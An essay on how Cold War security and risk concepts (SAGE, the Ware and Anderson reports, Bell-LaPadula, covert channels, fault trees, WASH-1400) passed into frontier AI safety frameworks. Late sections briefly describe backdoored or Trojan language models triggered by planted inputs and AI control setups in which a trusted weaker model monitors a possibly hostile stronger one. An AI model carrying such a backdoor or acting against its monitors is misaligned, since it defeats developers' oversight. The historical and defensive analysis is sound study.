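# How ideas of risk and security passed from Cold War systems through computing to AI safety

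## What is being traced, and through which institutions

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Much of the field's vocabulary is older than the field itself. Engineers, strategists and regulators used terms such as "risk threshold", "red team" and "safety case" in work on missiles, nuclear reactors and military computers, mostly decades before AI companies adopted them.

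Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses many of these terms in its 20 pages. It sets out the company's rules for deciding whether a new AI model is too dangerous to release. Google's staff begin with threat modelling, which means working out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. They then define "critical capability levels", the smallest set of abilities a model would need to contribute to such harm, and test new models against them. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google adds safeguards and tests them, partly through red teaming, in which people play the attacker. It estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains despite the safeguards, and supplements the estimate with a safety case, an argument that this risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to accept it. Google also subjects its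 computers to penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and follows "defense-in-depth", putting protection at every layer of a system.

That edition, version 3.1, dates from April 2026 and was still the newest in late September, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the same vocabulary and has a separate threat model for each kind of severe risk. Where did these terms come from, and how much of the older practice came with them?

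### Three kinds of link

A genealogy of a concept is a history of how particular people and institutions made and altered it, without assuming that its meaning stayed fixed. The method comes from philosophy, where Friedrich Nietzsche applied it to morality in 1887 and Michel Foucault to prisons and sexuality in the 1970s. Hill (1998) explains in *Genealogy* that both meant to overturn norms by revealing their origins. A history of technical terms can use the method without that aim. Lightbody (2025), in *Philosophical Genealogy*, describes how a genealogist traces a present-day idea back to strands that were once separate, and stresses that events could have gone otherwise. He also discusses the standard objection, the genetic fallacy, which is the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. The origin of a security scale in a Cold War think tank, for example, does not determine how well it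 suits AI.

Proving that one person took an idea from another is hard. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, asked for evidence that the borrower knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere and could not have reached it alone. Hyrkkänen went further and argued that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove (*Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, 1983). Institutions, however, leave contracts, staff lists, footnotes and standards that a historian can check.

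Documented descent is a link between an older and a newer use that such records can prove. Google's security levels are an easy case because Google cites, in a footnote, the RAND Corporation report that set them out. According to the same citation, Google adopts RAND's goals and principles for each level but not the concrete measures RAND listed. Google adds its own level, "2+", to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. It also uses the scale for models that speed up AI research, though it concedes that RAND did not design it for them. For "safety case", the glossary cites only a 2025 paper, so the footnotes alone cannot settle where Google's use of the term began.

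A borrowed word is an older term applied to a new practice that keeps little of the older method. To show that a word has been borrowed in this sense, a historian needs a description of the older method detailed enough to identify which parts are missing. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have kept the terms "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" while removing the substance of the methods behind them. This claim needs testing term by term, since usage varies even within one document. In one passage Google describes red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries attacking its systems, which is close to the military practice. Elsewhere it lists red teaming beside automated evaluations as a way to test a model's safeguards, and a reader can learn little about the method from the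 word alone.

A later analogy is a comparison between two practices that developed separately. The evidence for it is a chronology showing that each practice had its own history before the comparison was made. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the work of scholars who look to deterrence, arms control and the International Atomic Energy Agency for lessons about AI. A proposal for an AI counterpart to that agency does not show that AI developers learned their present methods from nuclear inspectors. An analogy can still influence later practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points to audits, safety buffers and other tools from nuclear safety and biosafety as possible models for AI. If a developer adopts one of them and cites the report, documented descent starts from that date.

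### The basic terms, applied to a valve

Suppose a computer in a chemical plant reads the temperature of a reaction vessel and opens a valve to let in cooling water. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a shut valve on a hot vessel. In engineering, risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. If the valve sticks shut once in a hundred years on average, one such failure in ten bursts the vessel, and a burst kills two people, the expected toll is 1/100 × 1/10 × 2, or 0.002 deaths a year. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Whether the plant is safe therefore depends partly on a decision about how much risk is too much. The risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody must act.

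A dismissed technician who wants the vessel to burst would be a threat, meaning someone with the intention and the means to do harm. The valve's computer accepts commands from anyone on the office network, and that weakness is a vulnerability. The hazard is the same as before, since a shut valve on a hot vessel is equally dangerous whether rust or sabotage shut it. But the arithmetic no longer works. Unlike rust, the technician can choose the hottest hour of the day and switch off the alarm first, so maintenance records are a poor guide to his behaviour. Security is the protection of a system or its information against deliberate attack or misuse, and a security engineer therefore needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack the system, what they want and what they can do. Some attacks involve no physical hazard, as when a rival copies the plant's formula.

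Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property. For the valve, the evidence might be years of test records, or a mathematical proof that the program never shuts the valve above a certain temperature. A safety case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

AI companies do not use these words uniformly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, stays close to the meaning security engineers would recognise, since it has developers specify the attackers' skills and intentions and the vulnerabilities in scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". Under that definition, the AI system can itself take the technician's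 place. Both Google and Anthropic rely on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which stronger safeguards become due. Estimating the likelihood of harm requires knowing more than a model's abilities, because it also depends on estimates of who would use the model and what would stop them.

### SAGE and the bodies around it

Several of the institutions that shaped this vocabulary grew up around the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), the first air-defence system of the United States. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own history, the Department of Defense turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for help with air defence after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and then developed bombers able to cross the Arctic. An Air Force committee under George Valley had recommended feeding radar data automatically into a central computer. MIT already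 had a candidate in Whirlwind, a digital computer built by Jay Forrester's group, and it founded Lincoln Laboratory in July 1951 to continue the work.

In the finished system, radar stations sent digital data over telephone lines to a direction centre. A computer there combined the reports into one picture of the airspace and tracked each aircraft. Air Force operators at display consoles judged which aircraft were hostile and assigned interceptors, and the computer helped guide them. The system was called "semi-automatic" because the operators and the computer shared the work. By 1963, according to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*, it had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres, and had cost more than the Manhattan Project.

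Programming the SAGE air defense system was too large a job for MIT. RAND, a non-profit research corporation in California that grew out of a 1946 Air Force project, began helping in April 1955. In November 1956 the RAND division doing this work became a separate organization, the System Development Corporation (SDC), with a $20 million contract to continue. MIT also had doubts about running an operational weapons system from a university. In July 1958 its engineers moved to a new non-profit company, MITRE, which took over the system engineering with more than 480 staff from Lincoln Laboratory. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, formed in 1961, bought electronic command systems of this type and later commissioned research on making computers secure.

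SAGE also led to time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace much of MIT's interest in it to the earlier air-defence work. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon created in 1958 to fund new technology, paid for time-sharing projects at both MIT and SDC. SDC used an IBM AN/FSQ-32, a type that planners had intended for SAGE's "Super Combat Centers", according to the volunteer-written Military Wiki. Schafer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, remembers learning on it as a trainee, when it could serve 24 people at a time.

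On a shared machine, one user's program might read another's data. This problem was important to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified American ones. *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)* (Misa, 2016) documents how SDC's machine and an NSA system called RYE shaped thinking about security before the Ware Report of 1970, the Pentagon study that specialists usually treat as the start of the field. Computer security therefore has a documented descent from SAGE through contracts, staff and a computer. This evidence links organisations, and the origin of any particular AI term needs separate proof.

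Other institutions had little to do with SAGE's computers but matter more for the history of risk. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, devised fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine, for the Minuteman missile. Boeing, a main contractor on that missile, developed them further. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, wrote computer security standards for civilian agencies. Renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, it now also publishes guidance on AI risk.

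### Machine learning and frontier developers

The AI systems discussed here are products of machine learning. Programmers run a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well on examples. An engineer can read the valve controller's program and compare it with a specification, but nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so its developers rely heavily on testing. The weights are stored as a file. A thief who copies it has the model and may be able to remove its safeguards, which is why Google treats the security of weights as part of safety. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Which models count as frontier changes over time. Google's definition covers models whose general capabilities come near or exceed those of its other models.

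### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | MIT founds Lincoln Laboratory, which designs SAGE |
| 1956 | SDC separates from RAND |
| 1958 | MITRE takes over SAGE's system engineering; the Pentagon creates ARPA |
| Early 1960s | Bell Laboratories devises fault trees; SDC and the NSA build early shared computers |
| 1967 | Willis Ware of RAND and Bernard Peters of the NSA set out the security problems of shared computers at a conference in Atlantic City |
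| 1970 | Ware's task force delivers its report to the Pentagon |
| 1972 | A panel under the consultant James Anderson proposes an $8 million Air Force research programme on secure computers |
| 1975 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission begins work |
| 1983 | The Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computers, the "Orange Book", effectively reach their final form |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
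| May 2024 | Google publishes its first *Frontier Safety Framework* |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy, asking developers for arguments that their models are safe where it had earlier relied on fixed "AI Safety Levels" |
| April 2026 | Google publishes version 3.1 of its framework |

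## Security as keeping secrets on a shared computer

Before time-sharing, military offices protected a computer that handled classified work much as they protected a filing cabinet, by keeping it in a guarded room. Most machines ran in batches. An operator fed in one person's program, collected the output and fed in the next. The main worry was the data a finished job left behind. People with different clearances could take turns on one machine, an arrangement known as periods processing, but Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains that security officers feared Top Secret data might still be in memory or on a disk when the next group started work. Some sites bought a separate computer for their most secret work despite the cost.

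Time-sharing put several people's programs and data in main memory together, while the users sat at terminals in other rooms or buildings, out of the operators' sight. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, universities could tolerate this. Designers at MIT had to stop one program from overwriting another, but few people there minded who read what, and users decided who could open their files. Even in the late 1980s, a system MacKenzie used at Edinburgh admitted anyone who typed the right four-letter password, which could be an English word. But in the armed services, a colonel may not show a Top Secret paper to an uncleared friend, even one he trusts, so a shared military computer had to enforce rules that its users could not waive.

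### The 1967 session and the systems before it

Willis Ware and Bernard Peters presented this problem to the computing profession in April 1967, at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) called it a security problem when the data were military and a privacy problem when they were civilian. He thought the civilian problem was less clearly structured. Peters spoke openly as an NSA employee, which was unusual because the agency seldom publicized its existence.

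Peters told the audience that programs "must be considered to be hostile". Manufacturers already sold memory protection that stopped a program from writing outside its own area, which was enough to contain a programmer's mistakes. But a spy can steal secrets just by reading them, so Peters wanted the machine to stop unauthorised reading as well. He made the monitor, now called the operating system, responsible for guarding everything else. He said that only a few small, well-tested pieces of it should have unrestricted access to memory, and that somebody in authority should approve the result. In the armed forces that would be a security officer, but he doubted that anyone could tell who was in charge in a university. He guessed that a properly designed monitor would cost about 10 per cent more than an ordinary one, which was an underestimate.

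*A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (Glaser, 1967) described an MIT system that made it hard for one or two people to destroy its audit records unnoticed. Glaser conceded that designers did not yet fully understand such systems.

Misa uses oral histories and declassified records on SDC's Q-32 and the NSA's RYE to place the origin of the field before this session. In *Computer Security, Part 2*, his introduction to the journal issue that carried Misa's article, Yost (2016) concludes that work on the problem inside the classified community truly began with these systems of the early and middle 1960s, and that Ware and Peters drew on them in Atlantic City. Ware's memoir, *RAND and the Information Evolution* (2008), supports this for RYE. Ware recalls that the NSA had built a remote-access system with a full set of access controls, that he knew its details,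 and that the chance to present a public paper about it made the session possible.

Written records from the time establish that the NSA had shared computers well before 1967, but not when its engineers began separating users by clearance. The NSA's history of its own general-purpose computers, compiled around the end of 1963, dates the delivery of RYE's first machine to August 1963. The agency planned 30 remote stations and expected service to begin around April 1964. RYE had two predecessors, the earlier of which had served analysts at remote stations since 1956. The history describes how RYE would rank jobs by priority and normally limit them to 30 minutes, but it does not mention clearance levels. Historians have to rely on other evidence to date the separation of users, such as Ware's recollection and Misa's interviews.

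### The Ware and Anderson Reports

A defence contractor in St. Louis used an IBM mainframe for classified work on a fighter aircraft and wanted to sell spare time on the machine to local businesses, which would connect from remote terminals. The Department of Defense discovered that it had no policy for this, so in October 1967 it set up a task force under Ware, with members from RAND, SDC, the NSA, the CIA, MIT, MITRE and IBM.

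The resulting study, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), is usually called the Ware Report. Its authorship note lists a 1968 NSA document on security procedures for RYE as a source of ideas for the part on management. Because of that acknowledgement and the NSA and SDC staff on the task force, the report's descent from the early systems counts as documented. The Pentagon classified the report Confidential because the presence of government members might have made it look like official policy, and civilian agencies and most of industry had no access to it until October 1975.

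Ware's group considered accidental disclosure and deliberate penetration, and left physical attack aside. One means of penetration was the "trap door", a way into the system that bypasses its controls. A programmer might build one to make later changes easier, intending to close it before the system went into service. A disloyal programmer might leave one open on purpose. A rare combination of settings might also open a path that the designers had overlooked. The group thought this last kind especially hard to rule out, because operating systems were already too large to test exhaustively.

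The task force's main proposal was to apply the rules for paper documents to the computer. Each user, terminal, file and job would have the label Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A user could read files at or below his own level if he also had any special clearance they required, such as the one for nuclear weapons data. But a program could produce an answer more sensitive than any of its inputs, for example by calculating the range of a missile from harmless-looking figures. SDC tackled part of this problem in its Adept-50 system, which MacKenzie and Pottinger describe as the first practical attempt to apply a mathematical model of military security. The system gave each new file the highest classification that the job had touched. Weissman warned at the start of *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* that the Department of Defense had not approved the system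 for classified data.

Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division thought that Ware's panel had listed the problems and offered almost no solutions. In February 1972 he commissioned another study under James Anderson, who had served on Ware's technical panel, as had another member of the new panel, Daniel Edwards of the NSA. The Anderson panel reported in October that no existing system could safely hold information that some of its users weren't cleared to see, and that working around this cost the Air Force $100 million a year. Whenever "tiger teams", experts assigned to break in, had attacked a system's controls, they had succeeded. Schell saw little use in repairing the holes they found, since a system might survive an attack only because the team lacked imagination.

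The panel took up two of Schell's ideas. The **reference monitor** is the requirement that whenever a program tries to reach another program, a file or a device, the system check the attempt against a list of what is permitted. The **security kernel** is the software that carries out these checks. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel looks up what the program may do and grants or refuses access. The panel insisted that no request be able to avoid the check, and that evaluators be able to establish that the check works in every case. If both conditions hold, the rest of the operating system can be full of errors, or written by an enemy, without exposing a secret.

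A small kernel is easier to examine and leaves a spy on the development team fewer places to hide a trap door. MITRE's demonstration version had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. When the Digital Equipment Corporation later built a kernel for its VAX computers, it kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network.

### Bell and LaPadula's two rules

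A kernel has to have rules to enforce. With Air Force money, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked these out at MITRE. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, took their starting point from general systems theory, which describes very different systems in one abstract mathematical language. In their model, "subjects" are people and the programs that act for them, and "objects" are things such as files. The state of the system at any moment includes a record of which subjects have access to which objects. Write *L(x)* for the security level of *x*, and number the levels from 0 for Unclassified to 3 for Top Secret. Leaving compartments aside, the two rules are:

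- **No read up** (the "simple security property"): subject *s* may read object *o* only if *L(s) ≥ L(o)*.
- **No write down** (the "\*-property", pronounced "star property"): *s* may read object *a* and write to object *b* at the same time only if *L(b) ≥ L(a)*.

In an office full of paper, the first rule is mostly enough, because supervisors trust a cleared clerk not to copy a secret paragraph into a public memo. They can't trust a program in the same way, because it may be a **Trojan horse**, a program that does its advertised job while secretly violating the security controls. Edwards brought the term into the field while serving on Anderson's panel.

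Suppose a major with a Secret clearance, level 2, runs a list-sorting program written by a spy with no clearance, level 0. Because the program runs on the major's behalf, it also has level 2. The first rule lets it open her secret list of radar sites, since 2 ≥ 2. It sorts the list as promised, then tries to copy it into an unclassified file that the spy can open. The first rule does not prevent this, because it does not cover writing, and the spy would later read an unclassified file at his own level, 0 ≥ 0. Under the second rule, the kernel refuses the copy because the program has a level 2 file open for reading and is trying to write to a level 0 file, and 0 is less than 2.

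The kernel does not have to identify the program as a Trojan horse, so the defence also works against Trojan horses that nobody has discovered. But it restricts legitimate programs in the same way, so the major cannot copy even a harmless sentence from a secret report into a public notice.

The rules also protect only against disclosure. A program at level 2 may write to a Top Secret file that it cannot read, and the two rules don't stop it from filling the file with nonsense. Ware's task force had also been concerned about damaged files, so the model covered less than the report had. MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that banks mostly cared more about stopping people from altering records than about stopping people from reading them.

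Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system remains secure if it starts in a secure state and every permitted change leads from one secure state to another. They called this the Basic Security Theorem. An evaluator therefore only has to check the starting state and each type of change, rather than imagine every possible attack. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel built exactly to such a model would be "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered.

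### What the model left out

Real systems needed exceptions almost at once. The print spooler, the program that sends documents to the right printer, must run at level 3 to handle a Top Secret document. If it then sends a Confidential document to the queue for a Confidential printer, it is writing to a lower level, which the second rule forbids. Designers therefore exempted the spooler and called it a **trusted subject**. File backup and network programs needed similar exemptions.

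Calling a program a "trusted subject" meant that designers had to rely on it never to mix information of different levels, because the kernel no longer prevented it. The term did not mean that the program was reliable, so somebody had to show that each exempt program would behave correctly even under attack. This could double the work. In Honeywell's SCOMP, an early secure system, the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code and the trusted software outside it had about 10,000 more.

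Programs could also communicate in ways that the model did not treat as communication. For example, a Top Secret program and an uncleared one might both be able to open the same unclassified file. To prevent confusion, the system blocks any program from changing a file while another is reading it. The Top Secret program can open the file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The uncleared program keeps trying to write to the file and notes when the system blocks it. Neither program has read up or written down, yet information has passed from Top Secret to Unclassified. Specialists call this a **covert channel**. In another type, one program keeps the processor busy until a certain moment, and the other reads the message from how long it has to wait.

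Such channels are slow. At one bit a second, a document of a million bytes would take about three months to leak. But a spy might prefer a 128-bit encryption key, which would take about two minutes.

Butler Lampson of Xerox introduced the term into the open literature in 1973, in a paper on what he called the **confinement problem**. He was thinking of customers of a computing service who want to be sure that nobody can read or change their data without permission. Defence specialists already knew of the phenomenon. A theoretical analysis in 1976 suggested that the problem has no general solution because it is equivalent to the halting problem, and no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Particular systems might still be manageable, but the projects of the 1970s could not remove every channel without slowing the machine badly for legitimate users. The field had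 hoped to prove leaks impossible, but now had to decide how fast a leak it would tolerate. The designers of a kernel for IBM's System/370, for example, settled for reducing the channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory attacked the theorem itself. In 1985 he described an imaginary computer, System Z, that responds to any request by lowering every subject and every object to the lowest level. Anyone can then read anything, but the state is still secure by the model's definition, because with everything at the same level no one is reading up or writing down. McLean argued that the theorem holds for this plainly useless machine. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) concluded more generally that no adequate definition of a secure system can be based on secure states alone.

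Bell rejected the criticism in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security* (1988). He argued that a model in science and engineering is an abstraction that helps people think about a problem, and that McLean had confused this with the sense of "model" used in the foundations of mathematics. He also argued that McLean had made errors of reasoning. Others close the gap with a further rule called tranquility. *Tranquility and BLP*, a set of university lecture slides, presents a weak version of the rule, which System Z breaks, under which labels may change only in ways that respect the spirit of the policy.

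MacKenzie and Pottinger leave open whether System Z refutes the model. System Z doesn't affect the example of the major, whose file keeps its label throughout. It does count against Schell's confidence in 1979, because a designer could satisfy the theorem and still build a machine that discloses everything. Somebody who understands what the labels are for has to supply the restriction on changing them.

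In the 1980s, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI, a research institute in California, proposed a different definition of security, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. The trick with the unclassified file is a breach under this definition, because the Top Secret program's behaviour changes what the uncleared program observes. Critics complained that it was even harder to build a useful computer that met the new definition.

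### Two cultures of secrecy

The people who developed these ideas published most of them, which put them at odds with an older tradition inside the NSA. Communications security, the protection of American messages, went back to the First World War. Its practitioners decided what equipment the government needed, gave manufacturers detailed instructions and kept the designs classified, because even the general layout of a cipher machine could help an enemy. Computer security was younger and depended on academics, who need to publish. Cipher designers wanted a very low probability that anyone would break the code, while the kernel builders hoped to prove that nobody could get in. George Jelen, an NSA officer writing in 1985, reasoned that if a system were provably impenetrable, keeping it secret would gain nothing. He also blamed timing, since communications security had matured when Americans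 generally trusted their government, while computer security had grown up around the time of Watergate.

Stephen Walker, who ran computer security policy at the Pentagon, wanted companies to build secure systems as ordinary products and a public body to evaluate them. He proposed housing that body at the National Bureau of Standards, outside the NSA. When he told the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, in August 1980, Inman pounded his desk and vowed to go to the President to stop it. Inman then offered to put the centre inside the NSA and agreed that it would not work the way communications security did. He had already settled this arrangement with Walker's superior. The new centre evaluated commercial systems against the Orange Book, but it lost its independence as the NSA merged its communications and computer security functions in 1985 and absorbed the centre's research and evaluation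 work in 1990.

AI companies now face a similar choice about what to publish. L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* reported that in July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found theoretical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms, neither of which threatened systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains how outsiders can check such findings. The attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, runs in a few hours, so anyone given the code can test whether it recovers the keys. The result on AES, a widely used cipher, is a subtler gain in speed. A computer-checkable proof would help verify it, but human experts would still have to confirm that the theorem had been stated correctly.

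Deciding whether to publish would be harder with a stronger result, such as a company's model finding a practical attack on an algorithm that banks and hospitals rely on. The company could publish the method so that others could check it, or warn the government privately and withhold the details.

Jelen's argument for openness applied to systems that nobody could break. When a breakable algorithm is already in use around the world, the same reasoning supports silence, at least until people have replaced it, because nobody can take back an attack once it is published. Silence would harm everyone the company had not warned. A hospital or a bank would not know which of its systems to replace first, and independent cryptographers could not check the attack for mistakes or look for a worse one related to it. The company's silence would resemble the NSA's old practice, but the analogy is a later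 one and imperfect, because the agency was hiding the designs of its own devices rather than an attack on other people's.

### Trojan, backdoor and trusted in machine learning

The Trojan horse has a documented history within computer security, from Edwards and the Anderson panel to Bell and LaPadula's second rule. Machine-learning researchers use the term for a model that behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in a picture, and then does what the attacker wants. The attacker plants this behaviour by tampering with the training examples or the weights. Researchers often use the term interchangeably with "backdoor", the modern name for Ware's trap door. In the 1970s, however, a Trojan horse was a program that the victim ran, while a trap door was a way past the controls.

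Machine learning borrowed the terms "backdoor" and "Trojan" from programmers, who had used them for decades, so an author who uses them may never have heard of Ware or Anderson. The idea of a hidden function behind a useful one carried over intact, though much less of the older method did. A reviewer can at least search a program's code for a trap door, but a model's weights contain no readable line where a reviewer could find the trigger. Bell and LaPadula limited where a program could write, which required no detection, while much of the work on backdoored models tries to detect or remove the hidden behaviour. An engineer who stops an AI agent from sending messages outside the company once it has read private files is enforcing something close to "no write down", but that too is a later analogy unless the engineer got the idea from Bell and LaPadula.

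"Trusted" had become a standard term by the time *Perspectives on Trusted Computer Systems* (Ware, 1988) reviewed its meaning and what private companies would need from such systems. It has reappeared in AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from models that might be acting against their developers. Researchers in that field use a "trusted" model, usually a weaker one they consider unlikely to deceive them, to monitor a stronger, "untrusted" one. They treat the stronger model as potentially hostile, as Peters treated programs in 1967. As with the print spooler, the arrangement fails if the trusted model misbehaves. But the kernel designers wanted proof that the spooler would behave, while AI researchers have to rely on tests and on the judgement that the weaker model lacks the ability to plot. This use, too, is best classed as a borrowed word. The "trustworthy AI" of policy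 documents is even further from the computing term, since "trustworthy" there has its ordinary meaning of deserving trust.

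## Risk as probability combined with damage

Engineers on the Minuteman, a nuclear missile that the US Air Force kept ready in underground silos, calculated how likely an accidental launch was. Any relay or switch can fail, so they could not hope to prove such a launch impossible, whereas the kernel designers hoped to prove that a computer could not leak a secret. Bell Laboratories devised a way to calculate this likelihood in its *Launch Control Safety Study* of September 1962, and in 1963 Boeing applied the method to a later version of the missile system. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprints two sections of the Bell study, which is clear evidence that Boeing got the method from Bell.

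The Air Force contract covered two kinds of accident. In an inadvertent launch, a fault ignites a missile's first stage when no launch is intended. In a faulty launch, the crew has orders to fire, but the missile malfunctions and an armed warhead lands outside the permitted area. Boeing and six other contractors each had to analyse the equipment they supplied. Their combined results gave a "Safety Constant" for each kind of accident, which was the probability that it would happen within a specified period. Confusingly, a higher Safety Constant means a less safe missile. The constant measures only probability, because the engineers had already settled the damage when they chose which accident to study.

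### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. The engineer works down from the top, asking what could cause each event, and stops at parts with known failure rates. Symbols called gates connect the levels. With an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the events below it exist at the same time. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough.

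Bell's engineers introduced the idea with a household water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve sticks (A) while the burner keeps heating the water. The burner keeps heating if the temperature gauge (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D) fails. In Boolean algebra, where multiplication stands for "and" and addition for "or", the burst is F = A(B + C + D).

If the events are independent, meaning that none makes another more likely, two rules turn the diagram into a probability:

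- **AND gate:** P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y)
- **OR gate:** P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X) × P(Y)

When both probabilities are small, the last term hardly matters and engineers simply add.

In an invented example, a missile launcher is in service for ten years. Over that time, a fault in the ignition circuit fires the missile directly with probability 0.001 (A). A false launch command arrives with probability 0.02 (B), but it has no effect unless the safety switch has also failed, which has probability 0.05 (C). The top event, an accidental launch, therefore occurs if A happens or if B and C both happen. The AND gate gives 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and adding A gives a total probability of about 0.0020.

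If a power surge with probability 0.01 both produces a false command and disables the safety switch, it adds a third route to the top event. The probability of the top event becomes 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.0120, which is six times the first estimate for the launcher. Better parts would reduce it only slightly, because it would still be about 0.011 even if B and C never happened on their own.

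Boeing warned its contractors about such errors. Its plan includes a proof that when the same failure appears on two branches, treating the branches as independent gives too low a probability at an AND gate. At an OR gate the result is either right or too high, and overestimating is the safer error. The remedy was to write the tree as a Boolean expression and simplify it before putting in any numbers. But this corrects only for shared causes drawn in the tree, so an engineer who overlooked the surge would still report 0.0020.

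The plan also had to account for how long failures last, because a broken part is dangerous only until somebody repairs it. If two parts fail at rates λ₁ and λ₂ and stay broken for τ₁ and τ₂, their failures coincide at a rate of about λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂). Suppose each part fails once in 1,000 days. Boeing assumed that a failure lasts 48 hours if normal maintenance finds and repairs it. In that case, the two failures would coincide about once in 685 years. If each failure goes unnoticed for 100 days, they would coincide about once in 14 years.

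Bell's engineers had worked out how much inspection reduces the chance of a double failure when crews can check only one of two such parts. One check halfway through the period reduces that chance by about 25 per cent, and nine evenly spaced checks reduce it by 45 per cent. No number of checks can reduce it by more than about half. The engineers were surprised to find that it makes no difference whether crews check the more or the less reliable part.

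All of this depended on failure rates for individual parts. Boeing took them from a Minuteman handbook of electronic parts and, lacking evidence to the contrary, applied a three-year rate to the full ten years. It assumed that failures were random and excluded human intervention from its definition of a fault, so the Safety Constant did not cover sabotage. Security engineers later drew similar diagrams for deliberate attacks and called them attack trees.

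Bell's engineers warned that people tend to trust numbers once they have them, "forgetting their shaky foundations", and insisted that their own figures were "not sacred". They calculated the chance that a stream of random signals would form a 56-bit launch code as 5.6 in 100,000 for ten launch sites over ten years. To make this easier to grasp, they restated it as one code in about 200,000 years, but no one could run the sites long enough to check it. They thought such figures were useful mainly for finding the critical parts of the system.

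Boeing later used fault trees for aircraft, including the planned Supersonic Transport. *Fault Tree for Safety*, Boeing's guide for managers and designers, gave the operating histories of similar systems as the best source of failure data. The Navy and the Air Force kept maintenance records, but these did not cover every way a part could fail under every level of stress. Boeing also ran crews through flight simulators, and it admitted that putting their abilities into numbers was slow and sometimes painful.

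### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators had an estimate of the damage from a reactor accident long before they had a calculated probability. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory examined what would happen if a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the laboratory concluded that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

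In the 1970s the Commission tried to replace that poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the Commission's staff led the three-year, $3 million project. According to the Commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some officials wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. The project produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400.

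Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees, which run in the opposite direction. An event tree starts with a trigger, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. The fault tree for each system gives the probability that it fails. For example, if a pipe burst once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then failed one time in 100, that path would lead to a meltdown once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team then estimated how much radioactivity each kind of accident would release and how many people it would harm, so the calculation included damage, which the Safety Constant had left out.

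Besides its appendix on failure data, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* devotes an appendix to "common mode failures", in which a single cause disables several parts, as the surge did in the hypothetical launcher.

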